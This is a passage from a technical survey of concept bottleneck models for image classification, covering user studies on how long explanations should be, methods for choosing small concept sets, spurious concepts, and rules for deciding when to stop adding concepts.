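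Precision also covers only the concepts that a model predicts are present. De Santis and colleagues show a great grey shrike that the VLG-CBM variant identified correctly, with "NOT large black spider" among the top concepts in its explanation. The reader learns almost nothing from this, because it is true of nearly every photograph of a bird. Srivastava and colleagues found that absent concepts made up 23.1% of the top five concepts in the label-free CBM's explanations, compared with 0.56% in VLG-CBM's.

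Panousis and Marcos tested whether people notice the difference by showing 50 participants 30 images each, with the model's active concepts and their contributions. Participants judged from the concepts whether the model had classified the image correctly, on a scale from "almost sure it's wrong" to "almost sure it's right". Panousis and Marcos call the average answer for each model "trust". It correlated at 0.97 with Clarity, 0.94 with precision, 0.63 with sparsity and −0.47 with accuracy.

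Judging by the p-values, these correlations are based on only eight models, too few to separate Clarity from precision alone. The study recorded how often people believed the model, but not how often they were right to believe it. If anything, they trusted the less accurate models more. Correct concepts make an explanation convincing, but this experiment doesn't show whether they help people catch wrong predictions.

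### What longer explanations cost people

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 2018) argues that nobody can set interpretability directly. A designer can change the number of features or reveal the model's workings, and then measure whether people can predict the model's output, how far they depart from its advice, and whether they notice its mistakes. An explanation of a given length could help with one of these but not the others.

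Some of the early measurements used decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) reports that people responded more slowly to longer rule sets and liked them less, but were hardly less accurate. Each extra unit of length added 3.8 to the response time in one regression and 3.3 in the other, presumably in seconds.

Extra ideas slowed people down more than extra length did. The researchers sometimes named a recurring combination of conditions, making it an "explicit cognitive chunk", and sometimes spelled it out wherever it occurred. Each additional chunk added 8.4 or 4.6 to the response time. In the 2018 results, people were faster when the chunks had no names. This contradicts the natural hypothesis, described in the follow-up *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage and colleagues,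 2019), that naming a chunk should save time because it shortens the rules.

A concept in a CBM is also a name for a combination of simpler features, so these results suggest that each concept adds to the reader's effort, even in a short list. The comparison isn't exact, because a reader has to learn what an invented name in a rule set stands for, while "red plumage" needs no explanation.

### Eight, sixteen and thirty-two concepts

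Ramaswamy and colleagues ran the most direct test of how many visual concepts people can use. They recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and divided them into four groups. Three groups saw explanations with 8, 16 and 32 concepts, respectively. The fourth saw ten example images for each possible answer, without any concepts.

Each participant worked through ten photographs of scenes such as shops and homes. For each photograph, the concept groups ticked the concepts they saw. The interface added up the scores for four candidate scenes as they ticked, and participants then chose the scene they thought the model had predicted. According to the appendix to the 2022 version of *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations*, the researchers used only photographs for which correct ticks would give the model's prediction the highest score.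 A participant who ticked every concept correctly could therefore always get the right answer by choosing the scene with the highest score.

| Explanation | Median time per image | Present concepts recognised | Model's answer predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| 10 example images | 11.6 s | | 60.0% |

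The last column gives the share of images for which the participants' ticks ranked the model's answer first. The example group had nothing to tick, so its figure is the share of correct guesses.

With more concepts, people spent longer on each photograph but less time on each concept, about 2.2 seconds with eight and 1.4 with 32. They also overlooked more of the concepts that were present. Yet the concepts they ticked led to the model's answer about equally often at all three lengths, perhaps because a longer list gives more chances to make up for an oversight. At every length, people did well above the 25% expected from guessing, but hardly better than with example images, which took less time. With roughly 30 people per group and a spread of more than 20 points within each, differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

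In the second part of the study, participants saw bar charts of how often explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts matched the model's predictions, and picked the length they preferred. Of the participants, 28% chose 8 concepts, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and only 6% chose 64, which leaves 12% for 4. Some wrote that correctness mattered most, while others thought the gain beyond 16 wasn't worth the extra concepts.

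Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should stay below 32 concepts. Participants' preferences support that as a rough limit, but the recognition results don't show a threshold at 32. Recognition fell more between 8 and 16 concepts than between 16 and 32, and 32 was the longest list tested.

Their figure is also the total number of concepts in the explanations, which all four candidate scenes shared, so it corresponds to the vocabulary of a small four-class model rather than to an NEC. A CBM with an NEC of 5 could need up to 20 different concepts to explain four classes, which is in the range where people recognised only about 60% of what was present.

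### Six concepts as an aid to decisions

In ordinary use, people care less about predicting a model's output than about getting the right answer. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested how well people do the latter in two studies. In one, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request". In the other, 342 people told two species of sparrow apart, using concepts such as "striped chest" and "white throat". Every model had six concepts, three for each class. The researchers kept the number small to avoid overloading participants, citing Ramaswamy and colleagues.

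Participants worked alone, saw the model's label, saw the label and the six detected concepts, or could also change the concepts and watch the label update. Each person classified ten items, of which the model got eight right and two wrong.

| Support | Emails, accuracy | Sparrows, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

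With emails, participants did better with any of the three kinds of support than alone, but adding concepts to the label did not reliably improve their results overall. With sparrows, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people without support, but they did not differ significantly from the label-only group. A participant who always accepted the model's label would have scored 80%, so people using the model did only slightly better than the model alone.

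Concepts helped people resist some wrong labels. When the model misjudged an email, people who saw the model's concepts but couldn't edit them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label.

Few people made full use of the editable concepts, and more than a third in each study never changed one. In the sparrow study, which used six clearly visible concepts, participants changed 33% of the concepts that the model had got wrong and 5% of those it had got right. In the email study, where the concepts are more a matter of opinion, they changed 22% and 9%. Real users may therefore benefit less from corrections than the results in earlier sections suggest, because in those tests a computer replaced scores with their true values.

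Those who did edit the sparrow concepts did better. Their accuracy was 86%, significantly above the 79% for the label alone. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that people who choose to edit may simply be more careful, but point out that excluding those who never edited made no difference with emails.

Editing concepts may also have made people more sceptical. In both studies, participants who changed concepts agreed less than the label-only group that the system could outperform a novice, although overall trust didn't differ significantly. People who check the concepts see the model's mistakes, so they could trust a model less if it shows a short list of wrong concepts than if it shows no list.

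### Is there a case for five?

None of these studies compared five concepts with any other number. Bogani and colleagues used six throughout, and the shortest list in Ramaswamy and colleagues' recognition task had eight. Srivastava and colleagues chose their NEC of 5 by judgement. They asked online workers to compare explanations, but both explanations in each comparison listed five concepts. The workers slightly preferred VLG-CBM's explanations to the label-free CBM's, with an average rating of 3.33 on a five-point scale where 3 means no preference.

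Recognition was best with the fewest concepts, which supports keeping lists short. But when people could see how much less correct a shorter explanation was, only about one in eight chose four concepts, and most chose between 8 and 32. The best length probably also depends on the task. Someone deciding whether to accept one diagnosis may want three or four strong reasons, while a developer looking for spurious concepts needs to see the weak ones too.

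Leakage is a better argument for a number near five. In M-CBM on CUB, the meaning of the concepts made a clear difference at an NCC of 3 to 5 but hardly any from 10 upwards, so an explanation at an NCC of 10 or more might be no more informative than a list of random words. This result comes from one dataset and one backbone, and the threshold could be quite different where the embedding separates the classes less well.

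A limit of five concepts also means different things depending on how the concepts are counted. With an NEC of 5, a user who wants to know why the model chose one sparrow species over another may have to read two lists of about five concepts each. If the aim is to reduce how much people read, the limit should apply to the concepts that separate the predicted class from the next most likely one, which neither NEC nor NCC measures. To choose that limit, researchers could show people the same model's decisions with 3, 5, 8 and 16 concepts and count how many of the model's mistakes they catch.

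## How is a small concept set chosen from a large pool?

A language model can generate far more concepts than anyone will read. Oikarinen and colleagues used GPT-3 to generate 9,087 candidates for ImageNet, and Yang and colleagues prompted it for 500 sentences about each class. Testing every subset is infeasible, since there are more than 10²⁰ ways to choose ten concepts from 500. Designers therefore use faster selection methods, which differ in their selection criteria, whether they need labelled images, and which of the three counts they reduce.

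### Cleaning the pool

Most methods begin by deleting candidates that no model should use. On CIFAR-10, Oikarinen and colleagues started with 177 phrases and applied five filters:

1. Deleting phrases longer than 30 characters left 174.
2. Deleting phrases too close to a class name, such as "a cat", left 164.
3. Deleting near-duplicates, such as "4 wheels" when the list already had "four wheels", left 154.
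4. Deleting phrases that CLIP hardly matched to any training image, such as "passengers", left 147.
5. Deleting concepts that the concept layer failed to learn, such as "a coffee mug", left 142.

The filters barely affected accuracy, which was 86.26% with them and 86.56% without. They made the explanations more useful, because without them the three largest weights for "automobile" belonged to "cars", "car" and "a car". Filtering also made the next step feasible on ImageNet, where training a head on the whole pool needed more memory than Oikarinen and colleagues had.

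### Rewarding variety

LaBo, Yang and colleagues' method from 2022, selects concepts class by class. For a class y with candidate set S, it looks for the subset C that maximises

F(C) = a₁ × (sum of D(c) over the concepts c in C) + a₂ × (sum over every candidate in S of its similarity to the nearest concept in C)

The constants a₁ and a₂ weight the two parts. The first part rewards concepts that discriminate between classes. To compute D(c), LaBo averages CLIP's score for the concept over each class's training images, divides these averages by their total to get shares p, and sums p × log p over the classes. With two classes, a concept with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 gets D = −0.33, while one that fits both classes equally gets −0.69.

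The second part rewards coverage, which is the sum of each candidate's highest similarity to any chosen concept. Suppose the candidates for "cardinal" are "red plumage", "bright red feathers" and "thick beak". The first two have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.2 to the third. Choosing the two red phrases gives a coverage of 1 + 1 + 0.2 = 2.2. Choosing "red plumage" and "thick beak" gives 1 + 0.9 + 1 = 2.9.

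LaBo builds the set greedily, each time adding the concept that raises F the most. F is submodular, which means that a concept adds no more to a large set than to a smaller set inside it. For such functions, a classic theorem guarantees that the greedy set scores at least 63% as high as the best set of the same size. (The theorem also requires that adding a concept never lowers F. Since D is never positive, one must first add a constant to it, which doesn't change the choice.)

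Yang and colleagues compared this rule with simpler ones, using 50 concepts per class and averaging accuracy over eleven datasets:

| Selection rule | One training image per class | All training images |
|---|---|---|
| Highest similarity to the class | 54.59% | 84.88% |
| Random | 59.24% | 85.06% |
| Coverage only | 59.73% | 85.60% |
| Discrimination only | 60.99% | 85.31% |
| Both | 63.03% | 85.71% |

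The full rule beat random choice by 3.8 points with one image per class, but by less than a point with all the images. Random choice is a strong baseline here because it draws from sentences that GPT-3 wrote about the class. Choosing the phrases most similar to the class did worse than random choice, probably because those phrases tend to repeat one another.

LaBo's selection rule gave better accuracy, but its concepts matched only 14.1% of their top-scoring images in the annotation test described earlier, compared with 22.5% for randomly chosen concepts. Yang and colleagues suggest that the rule tends to select specific, varied phrases, which are harder for CLIP to recognise.

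Selection also mattered most for short lists in more recent experiments by Shi and colleagues, who ranked concepts by how strongly the class names activated them. On ImageNet, accuracy was 4.64 points higher with ranked concepts than with random ones for lists of 500, and 2.94 points higher for lists of 1,000. On CUB, ranked concepts gave accuracy 27.7 points higher for lists of 50 but 5.4 points lower for lists of 200. A ranking scores each concept separately, so it can fill a list with overlapping concepts.

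### Finding useful directions before naming them

Yan and colleagues reversed the usual order in 2023. Their method first learns which directions in the embedding space would be useful, then looks for phrases that point the same way:

1. Create K free vectors, each as long as a CLIP embedding, with no names attached.
2. Train them together with a classification head, using the class labels.
3. During training, penalise vectors that stray from the region where the text embeddings lie.
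4. Replace each vector with the most similar phrase in the pool, without using any phrase twice.
5. Discard the head and train a new one on CLIP's scores for the chosen phrases.

The penalty in step 3 is the Mahalanobis distance. If μ is the average text embedding and S is the table of variances and covariances of the text embeddings, a free vector e has the distance

√((e − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (e − μ))

The penalty measures distance relative to how much the text embeddings vary in each direction. A vector two units from the average has a distance of 1 if the standard deviation in that direction is 2, but a distance of 4 if the standard deviation is 0.5. Without the penalty, the free vectors could end up far from any phrase. Even with it, a vector can lie in a gap between phrases, so the final accuracy depends on how well the pool covers the region.

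With equal numbers of concepts, the method usually did better than LaBo. It was 3.0 points ahead with 200 concepts on CUB and 6.3 points ahead with 102 concepts on a flower dataset. With 100 concepts on CIFAR-100, the two were nearly tied, at 75.12% and 75.10%. LaBo needs at least one concept for every class, whereas a free vector can separate many classes at once. Yan and colleagues also tried grouping the text embeddings into K clusters and taking the phrase nearest to each centre. This did about as well as choosing phrases at random, so picking varied concepts wasn't enough without information about the task.

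### Adding one concept at a time

Orthogonal matching pursuit, an algorithm from signal processing, builds the set one concept at a time. In each round, it picks the concept whose score correlates best with the remaining error, refits all the weights, and computes the new error.

Suppose the target is the total for "cardinal" and the pool has three concepts. The target and all scores have variance 1.

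| Concept | Correlation with target | Correlation with "red plumage" |
|---|---|---|
| Red plumage | 0.80 | 1 |
| Bright red feathers | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Thick beak | 0.60 | 0.30 |

**Round 1.** "Red plumage" has the highest correlation and gets a weight of 0.80. It explains 0.80² = 64% of the target's variance.

In round 2, the error is the target minus 0.80 times the "red plumage" score. Its covariance is 0.78 − 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.06 with "bright red feathers" and 0.60 − 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.36 with "thick beak", so the algorithm picks "thick beak". Refitting gives weights of 0.68 for "red plumage" and 0.40 for "thick beak", and the two concepts together explain 78% of the variance.

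Choosing the two concepts with the highest initial correlations would have given the two red phrases, which explain only 66%. Refitting also corrects the weight for plumage from 0.80 to 0.68, because the first-round weight included some of the beak's effect.

Some recent methods use the same idea with a different target. Gong and colleagues add the concept that most reduces the error in reconstructing the image embeddings. This needs no class labels, but it can select concepts that capture variation unrelated to the classes. Stammer and colleagues instead use the error in reproducing a trained network's output.

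Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar use a simpler greedy procedure, which considers concepts in the order that a language model proposes them. A concept has to pass two tests:

- **Its scores must vary.** The method sorts the scores into buckets and computes their entropy, which is zero if every image falls into the same bucket. With ten buckets the threshold is 0.1. A concept with 95% of the images in one bucket and 5% in another has an entropy of 0.20 and passes, so this test removes only concepts that hardly vary at all.
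- **It must reduce the cross-validated error.** The method trains the head with and without the concept on part of the data and compares the errors on the rest. (The formula in the paper has the inequality the wrong way round, but the text says to keep a concept if the error improves.)

In the experiments, any improvement was enough to add a concept to the list, so a useless concept could be added by luck. In leave-one-out cross-validation, a common version of the test, this happens about 16% of the time even with large samples, so a thousand useless candidates would add about 160 concepts. Requiring a minimum improvement would exclude most of them. The order in which candidates are tested also matters, because the first of two near-synonyms will usually keep the second out.

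### Penalising the weights

Instead of searching for a set, a designer can train the head on the whole pool and make every weight costly. The elastic net, which Oikarinen and colleagues used in 2023, minimises

(sum of the classification losses) + λ × [(1 − α) × ½‖W‖² + α‖W‖₁]

Here ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights, ‖W‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α sets the mix of the two sums.

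Only the absolute-value part of the penalty makes weights exactly zero. Suppose three uncorrelated concepts have best weights of 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1 under a squared-error loss, and λ is 0.3. An absolute-value penalty subtracts 0.3 from each weight, stopping at zero, which gives 1.7, 0.2 and 0. A squared penalty instead divides each original weight by 1.3, which gives 1.54, 0.38 and 0.08, so all three concepts stay in the model. Oikarinen and colleagues set α to 0.99 and adjusted λ until each class had 25 to 35 nonzero weights.

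They also trained the same models without the sparsity constraint, which shows what it cost:

| Dataset | Vocabulary size (K) | Sparse head | Dense head | Cost of sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 86.40% | 87.50% | 1.10 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 824 | 65.13% | 67.93% | 2.80 points |
| Places365 | 2,202 | 43.68% | 48.25% | 4.57 points |
| ImageNet | 4,505 | 71.95% | 74.09% | 2.14 points |
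| CUB | 211 | 74.31% | 74.25% | −0.06 points |

Sparsity did not reduce accuracy on CUB. The sparse and dense heads differed in accuracy by 0.06 points, which is well within the variation between training runs. The dense head has 42,200 weights to learn from about 6,000 photographs, and Oikarinen and colleagues report that it began to overfit. Sparsity reduced accuracy most on Places365, a dataset of scenes such as boardwalks and ice cream parlours.

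They also applied the penalty directly to the backbone's unnamed features. The resulting classifier was 3.4 to 6.8 points less accurate than the sparse CBM on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Places365, but 1.7 points more accurate on CUB and 2.4 points more accurate on ImageNet. The backbones for CUB and ImageNet had been trained on those classes, so a few of their features probably already identified each class well. When the backbone was trained on another task, named concepts seem to work better than unnamed features as inputs to a sparse head.

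The elastic net mainly reduces NEC. It removes a concept from the vocabulary only if it sets that concept's weight to zero for every class. Wang and Paschke (2026), in *Concept Flow Models*, use a similar penalty to reduce the total number of concepts. They fit a classifier with an absolute-value penalty, add up each concept's absolute weights over all classes, and keep the concepts with the highest sums. They then discard the fitted weights and train the final model on the kept concepts. Since the first classifier only ranks the concepts, a sample of about 15,000 images is enough for large datasets.

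### Switching concepts on and off for each image

Panousis, Ienco and Marcos (2023), in *Sparse Linear Concept Discovery Models*, put a gate on every concept. The gate is a Bernoulli variable, meaning that it is either 1 or 0, with some probability q of being 1. The model computes q from the image's embedding, so different images can use different concepts. A concept contributes to a class total only when its gate is open:

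contribution = gate × score × weight

Training compares each q with a small target probability p, set to 0.0001, and charges a penalty for the difference:

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The penalty for a gate is 0.04 if it is open 1% of the time, 3.9 if it is open half the time, and 9.1 if it is open 99% of the time. The training loss is the classification loss plus these penalties multiplied by a small constant, so a gate stays open only for images where the concept improves the prediction enough to outweigh the penalty. An on-off switch has no usable gradient, so the gates take values between 0 and 1 during training.

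The table shows results with a mid-sized version of CLIP. The counts come from the reported percentages of open gates.

| Dataset | Vocabulary size (K) | Average open gates per image | Accuracy without gates | Accuracy with gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 2 | 94.45% | 95.30% |
| CUB | 211 | 28 | 75.10% | 79.50% |
| Places365 | 2,202 | 176 | 54.40% | 52.58% |
| ImageNet | 4,505 | 314 | 77.90% | 79.30% |

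On three of the four datasets, accuracy rose even though the model used far fewer concepts per image. One reason could be that the gates carry information about the label. The model learns them from the class labels and computes them from the whole embedding, and nothing requires a gate to reflect the meaning of its concept.

A later comparison by Panousis and Marcos supports this suspicion. They tested a model that kept the 32 concepts with the highest CLIP scores for each CUB photograph. It was 43.2% accurate, and annotators had marked 17.1% of its active concepts as present. Their strictly gated CLIP model, described earlier, was 33 points more accurate with fewer than half as many concepts, but the share of its active concepts marked as present was only about one point higher.

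Panousis and Marcos also compared Bernoulli gates with two other ways of learning which concepts to switch on: an absolute-value penalty and a penalty on the number of active concepts. At similar sparsity, all three were about equally accurate, but they differed much more in whether the active concepts were correct. Bernoulli gates scored highest in most tests on Clarity, which combines accuracy, sparsity and precision, but the absolute-value penalty did better on a dataset of scenes with CLIP scores.

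### Sharing concepts between classes

When a language model writes concepts class by class, the pool contains many repeats, such as "a tail" for horses, dogs and airplanes. LaBo keeps a separate list for each class and can include the same feature many times. Label-free CBMs merge the concepts into one list that every class can use, so a prediction can depend on concepts written for unrelated classes.

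Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models*, propose a compromise called PS-CBM. Each concept belongs to a particular group of classes. In their CIFAR-10 model, "headlights" belongs to cars and trucks, while "a beak" belongs only to birds. The method works as follows:

1. **Generate.** The multimodal model GPT-4o receives each class name with a few varied example images, and lists visible features.
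2. **Filter.** A concept stays if its four best CLIP scores among the images of its class average more than 0.20.
3. **Merge.** The method compares the scores of every pair of concepts across the training images. It keeps the concept with the most near-matches, deletes those matches, and repeats. The surviving concept takes over the classes of the deleted ones.
4. **Limit.** Each class may keep only a few concepts that no other class uses, from none to eight.
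5. **Label and train.** An image counts as showing a concept if its class is in the concept's group and the CLIP score is above 0.20. The concept layer learns these labels, and an elastic-net head learns the classes.

Step 3 merges concepts that get nearly the same scores across images, even if their wording differs. The required cosine similarity, between 0.9996 and 0.9999, is less strict than it looks, because CLIP scores are all positive and vary little, so even unrelated concepts have similar lists of scores. If the scores average 0.22 with a standard deviation of 0.02, two uncorrelated concepts already have a cosine of 0.992, and a threshold of 0.9996 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.95. The drawback is that different features that nearly always appear together, such as feathers and a beak, could also merge.

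Zhao and colleagues compared PS-CBM with eight other CBMs on eleven datasets, using the same small version of CLIP as the backbone. The table includes six of the eight.

| Method | Average number of concepts (K) | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PS-CBM | 545 | 78.3% |
| DN-CBM | 8,192 | 77.3% |
| VLG-CBM | 732 | 75.2% |
| LM4CV (Yan and colleagues) | 873 | 73.4% |
| Label-free CBM | 718 | 72.9% |
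| LaBo | 7,900 | 72.8% |
| Res-CBM, which expands its set step by step | 291 | 71.8% |

PS-CBM had the highest accuracy of the nine on every dataset, with a fifteenth as many concepts as the runner-up.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection, because the methods also differ in how they generate, score and label concepts. PS-CBM beat the linear probe on all eleven datasets, by about two points on average, and choosing fewer concepts can't fully explain that lead. Step 5 may be part of the reason, since it allows the same labelling shortcut that let VLG-CBM reach high accuracy with meaningless names. A concept that belongs to one class is particularly close to being a class label. Retraining PS-CBM with random names would show how much of its lead depends on the shortcut.

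In a more direct test, Zhao and colleagues changed only how classes shared concepts. Partial sharing was more accurate than either separate lists or one common list. They also varied how many unshared concepts each class could have. Accuracy rose sharply when each class could have one, and levelled off after two.

The method is sensitive to the threshold of 0.20. Raising it to 0.25 removed only 87 of the 545 concepts but lowered average accuracy from 78.4% to 72.7%. The same threshold determines which images count as showing a concept, so raising it also changed the training labels. Lowering the threshold to 0.10 reduced average accuracy by about two points.

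### Cost, labels and near-synonyms

| Method | Needs class labels to select? | Main cost | What happens to near-synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaBo | Yes | CLIP scores and a quick greedy search | It avoids them within a class but not between classes |
| Learned search | Yes | Training K free vectors and two heads | It may keep several, as it only forbids exact repeats |
| Matching pursuit | Only if the target is the label | One pass through the pool per added concept | It usually keeps one |
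| Cross-validation filter | Yes | Several new heads for every candidate | It usually keeps the first |
| Elastic net | Yes | One large fit on the whole pool | It may keep one or divide the weight |
| Bernoulli gates | Yes | A second table of weights as large as the concept layer | It may open either gate or both |
| PS-CBM | Yes | Comparing every pair of concepts | It merges them |

With a large pool, the cross-validation filter is usually the slowest method because it trains new heads, whereas matching pursuit only computes a correlation for each candidate. The elastic net is practical even for ImageNet once the obvious duplicates are gone. After saving the backbone's and CLIP's outputs, Oikarinen and colleagues could train any of their models in under four hours on one GPU. When they left near-duplicates in the ImageNet pool, the solver couldn't make the head sparse enough, and accuracy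 fell by about a point.

Near-synonyms make the selected set unstable. In the matching-pursuit example, "red plumage" has a correlation of 0.80 with the target and "bright red feathers" has 0.78. If the scores are normally distributed, a sample of 60 photographs will rank them in the wrong order 28% of the time, and a sample of 600 about 3% of the time. The mistake hardly affects accuracy, since "bright red feathers" and the beak concept together explain 76% of the variance, compared with 78% for "red plumage" and the beak concept. But a person comparing two versions of the model would see different explanations for the same bird.

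When Oikarinen and colleagues asked GPT-3 for a new pool of concepts for ImageNet and repeated the whole procedure, accuracy was 71.89%, compared with 71.95% before, but the concepts and weights behind individual decisions could be quite different. Stable accuracy therefore doesn't show that the concept set is stable. Designers can check the set directly by repeating the selection on random halves of the data and counting how many concepts recur. *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026), which uses Bernoulli gates to detect AI-generated pictures, similarly checks its selection across random seeds.

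The squared part of the elastic net makes selection more stable. If two concepts have identical scores, weights of 2 and 0 give the same predictions and the same absolute-value penalty as weights of 1 and 1. The squares add up to 4 for the first pair and 2 for the second, so the squared penalty is lower when both concepts are kept. Keeping both makes the explanation longer, and the squared penalty has only a weak effect when α is 0.99.

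*ReCBM* (2026) accounts for correlations between concepts when ranking them. It scores each concept by multiplying how much the prediction depends on it by how poorly the other concepts can reconstruct it. Two near-synonyms could then both rank low, since each can be reconstructed from the other. To avoid losing both, the search also requires that the model can recover the omitted concepts from those it keeps.

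### Keeping spurious concepts out

Any method that selects concepts by training accuracy can pick a spurious one. "Sandy beach", from the earlier turtle example, would score well on LaBo's measure of discrimination and get a large weight in an elastic net. Ordinary cross-validation doesn't help, because the held-out photographs show the same beaches. Selecting without labels can also pick spurious concepts, because backgrounds account for much of the variation in photographs.

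The simplest remedy is to have an expert screen the concepts, as in Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's test on cats and dogs. At five seconds per concept, an expert would need about 45 minutes for 545 concepts and more than 11 hours for 8,192.

Screening only the selected concepts is quicker than screening the whole pool, but a spurious concept may already have kept a good one out. In the earlier toy model, concept A (the animal) explains 50% of the label's variance in training on its own. Once concept B (the background) is in the set, adding A explains only another 3%, so a method that requires a gain of 5% would reject A. If the expert then deletes B, nothing useful is left. The designer should therefore remove spurious concepts from the pool and rerun the selection until the expert accepts the whole list.

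Screening can also fail because an expert may not know that a medical feature is typical of one hospital's equipment, or because the head can sometimes reconstruct an image's background from concepts that don't mention it.

Data from several environments, such as different hospitals or habitats, can reveal spurious concepts that nobody thought of. Instead of holding out random photographs, the designer holds out a whole environment, or judges each concept by its worst result across environments. Suppose 90% of the training photographs come from a place where B is as informative as before, and 10% from a place where its signal is only a quarter as strong:

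| Concept | First place | Second place | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (animal) | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| B | 97.7% | 69.1% | 94.8% |

Selecting on all the photographs together picks B, while selecting on the worst place picks A.

This test works only if the spurious correlation differs between the environments. If both hospitals photograph malignant lesions with a ruler beside them, the ruler will pass the test. The designer also needs to know which hospital each image came from and have enough images from each. With 50 photographs from the second hospital, the estimate for A would have a standard error of about five percentage points, so the test could detect the gap between A and B but would miss much smaller gaps.

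## How do practitioners decide when to stop adding concepts?

Designers use a stopping rule to decide where a ranked list of concepts should end. They may track the error on held-out data, fix the length of the explanation, or compare the short list with a larger model. On one curve discussed below, the answer ranges from 8 to 312 concepts depending on the rule.

### A validation curve with a tolerance

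The simplest rule is to plot error on held-out examples against the number of concepts, K, and choose the smallest K whose error is within a set tolerance of the lowest. Designers allow this tolerance because the curve is usually flat near its lowest point, so the K with the lowest error can be much larger than one that is almost as good.

For 600 training examples, the least-squares formula used earlier gives an error of 0.143 with 50 concepts, 0.128 with 60, and 0.120 with 80 or 90. A 10% tolerance allows an error of up to 1.1 × 0.120 = 0.132, so the smallest of these sizes within the limit is 60. A 5% tolerance lowers the limit to 0.126, which raises the smallest size to 80.

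A tolerance set as a percentage of the lowest error can be more generous than it looks, because some of that error may be noise that no concept can remove. Here, noise accounts for 0.100 of the lowest error, so the 10% tolerance of 0.012 is 60% of the 0.020 that depends on the concepts. On a task without noise, the same 10% would be much stricter. A tolerance is easier to defend in practical units, such as extra misdiagnoses per thousand patients.

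The one-standard-error rule takes the tolerance from the data instead. The designer calculates the standard error of the best model's held-out score, then chooses the smallest model within one standard error of it. For an accuracy p measured on n images, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

In Shi and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, accuracy was 77.54% with 1,000 concepts, 80.38% with 2,000 and 81.74% with all 4,751. The one-standard-error rule picks the smallest set whose accuracy is within one standard error of the best. With 500 validation images, the standard error would be 1.7 points, and the rule would pick 2,000 concepts. With 50,000 images, it would be 0.17 points, and only the full list would qualify. The rule keeps a designer from adding concepts for gains that may be due to chance, but it doesn't settle whether 1.4 points of accuracy are worth 2,751 more concepts.

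The usual calculation also overstates the uncertainty when all the models are tested on the same images. If one model is right and the other wrong on 5% of the 500 images, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is 1.0 point, and the list of 2,000 would no longer qualify.

Measuring accuracy across the full range of concept counts is safer than stopping the first time added concepts bring only a small gain, because gains can grow later, as they did with Shi and colleagues' randomly chosen concepts on CUB. Retraining at every size takes time, but Stammer and colleagues train a single model that works with the first k concepts in its ordered list, for any k, so one training run can supply all the measurements.

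### A target NEC

A designer who cares most about short explanations can fix NEC and accept whatever accuracy results. Srivastava and colleagues reach a target NEC in four steps:

1. Start with the strongest elastic-net penalty, which leaves the fewest nonzero weights in the head.
2. Relax the penalty in small steps and save the weights each time. They use 50 values evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, the weakest being 1/500 of the strongest, so each is about 12% below the one before.
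3. Take the saved weights whose NEC is closest to the target.
4. Set the smallest weights to zero until NEC matches the target exactly.

For 200 bird species, an NEC of 5 means 1,000 nonzero weights. If the closest saved head has 1,060, its NEC is 5.3, and the last step deletes the 60 smallest weights to reach the target. Deleting weights can only lower NEC, so the designer needs a saved head with an NEC at or above the target. That NEC should also be close to the target, since heavy pruning can change many decisions, as the earlier test on CUB showed.

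To summarise the trade-off between accuracy and length, Srivastava and colleagues also average accuracy over NEC values of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. The last column below, calculated from the two before it, gives the average without the result at 5.

| Dataset and backbone | Method | NEC 5 | Average, NEC 5–30 | Average, NEC 10–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, CLIP-RN50 | VLG-CBM | 59.74% | 62.70% | 63.3% |
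| ImageNet, CLIP-RN50 | Label-free CBM | 52.88% | 62.24% | 64.1% |
| ImageNet, CLIP-RN50 | Random layer | 18.04% | 39.63% | 43.9% |
| CUB, ResNet-18 | VLG-CBM | 75.79% | 75.82% | 75.8% |
| CUB, ResNet-18 | Label-free CBM | 53.51% | 69.11% | 72.2% |
| CUB, ResNet-18 | Random layer | 68.91% | 73.44% | 74.3% |

Average accuracy across NEC values can hide which model is better at a particular value. On ImageNet, VLG-CBM has the higher average only because of its large lead at an NEC of 5. The label-free CBM is slightly more accurate at NECs from 10 to 30.

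On CUB, the results support stopping at an NEC of 5. Raising NEC further barely improves VLG-CBM's accuracy but adds more than five points to that of the random layer, whose concepts are meaningless. VLG-CBM's lead therefore shrinks from 6.9 points to about 1.5.

The weakness of this rule is that the data don't determine the target, and the user studies described earlier don't support a particular number. The target is also an average. Most species in the CUB model have about five nonzero weights, but a few have more, and those may be the hardest to check. A low NEC also doesn't limit K, so an expert who has to review the whole vocabulary may still face thousands of concepts.

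### Keeping a fixed share of the full model's performance

A retention target starts from a model with all the concepts and looks for a small subset that performs nearly as well. *ReCBM* applies this to a model that can fill in missing concepts from related ones. It measures two ratios:

- **Concept retention** is the F1 score for predicting all the concepts from the subset, divided by the full model's F1 score. (F1 combines the share of predicted concepts that are correct with the share of true concepts that the model finds.)
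- **Task retention** is the subset's accuracy on the final labels, divided by the full model's accuracy.

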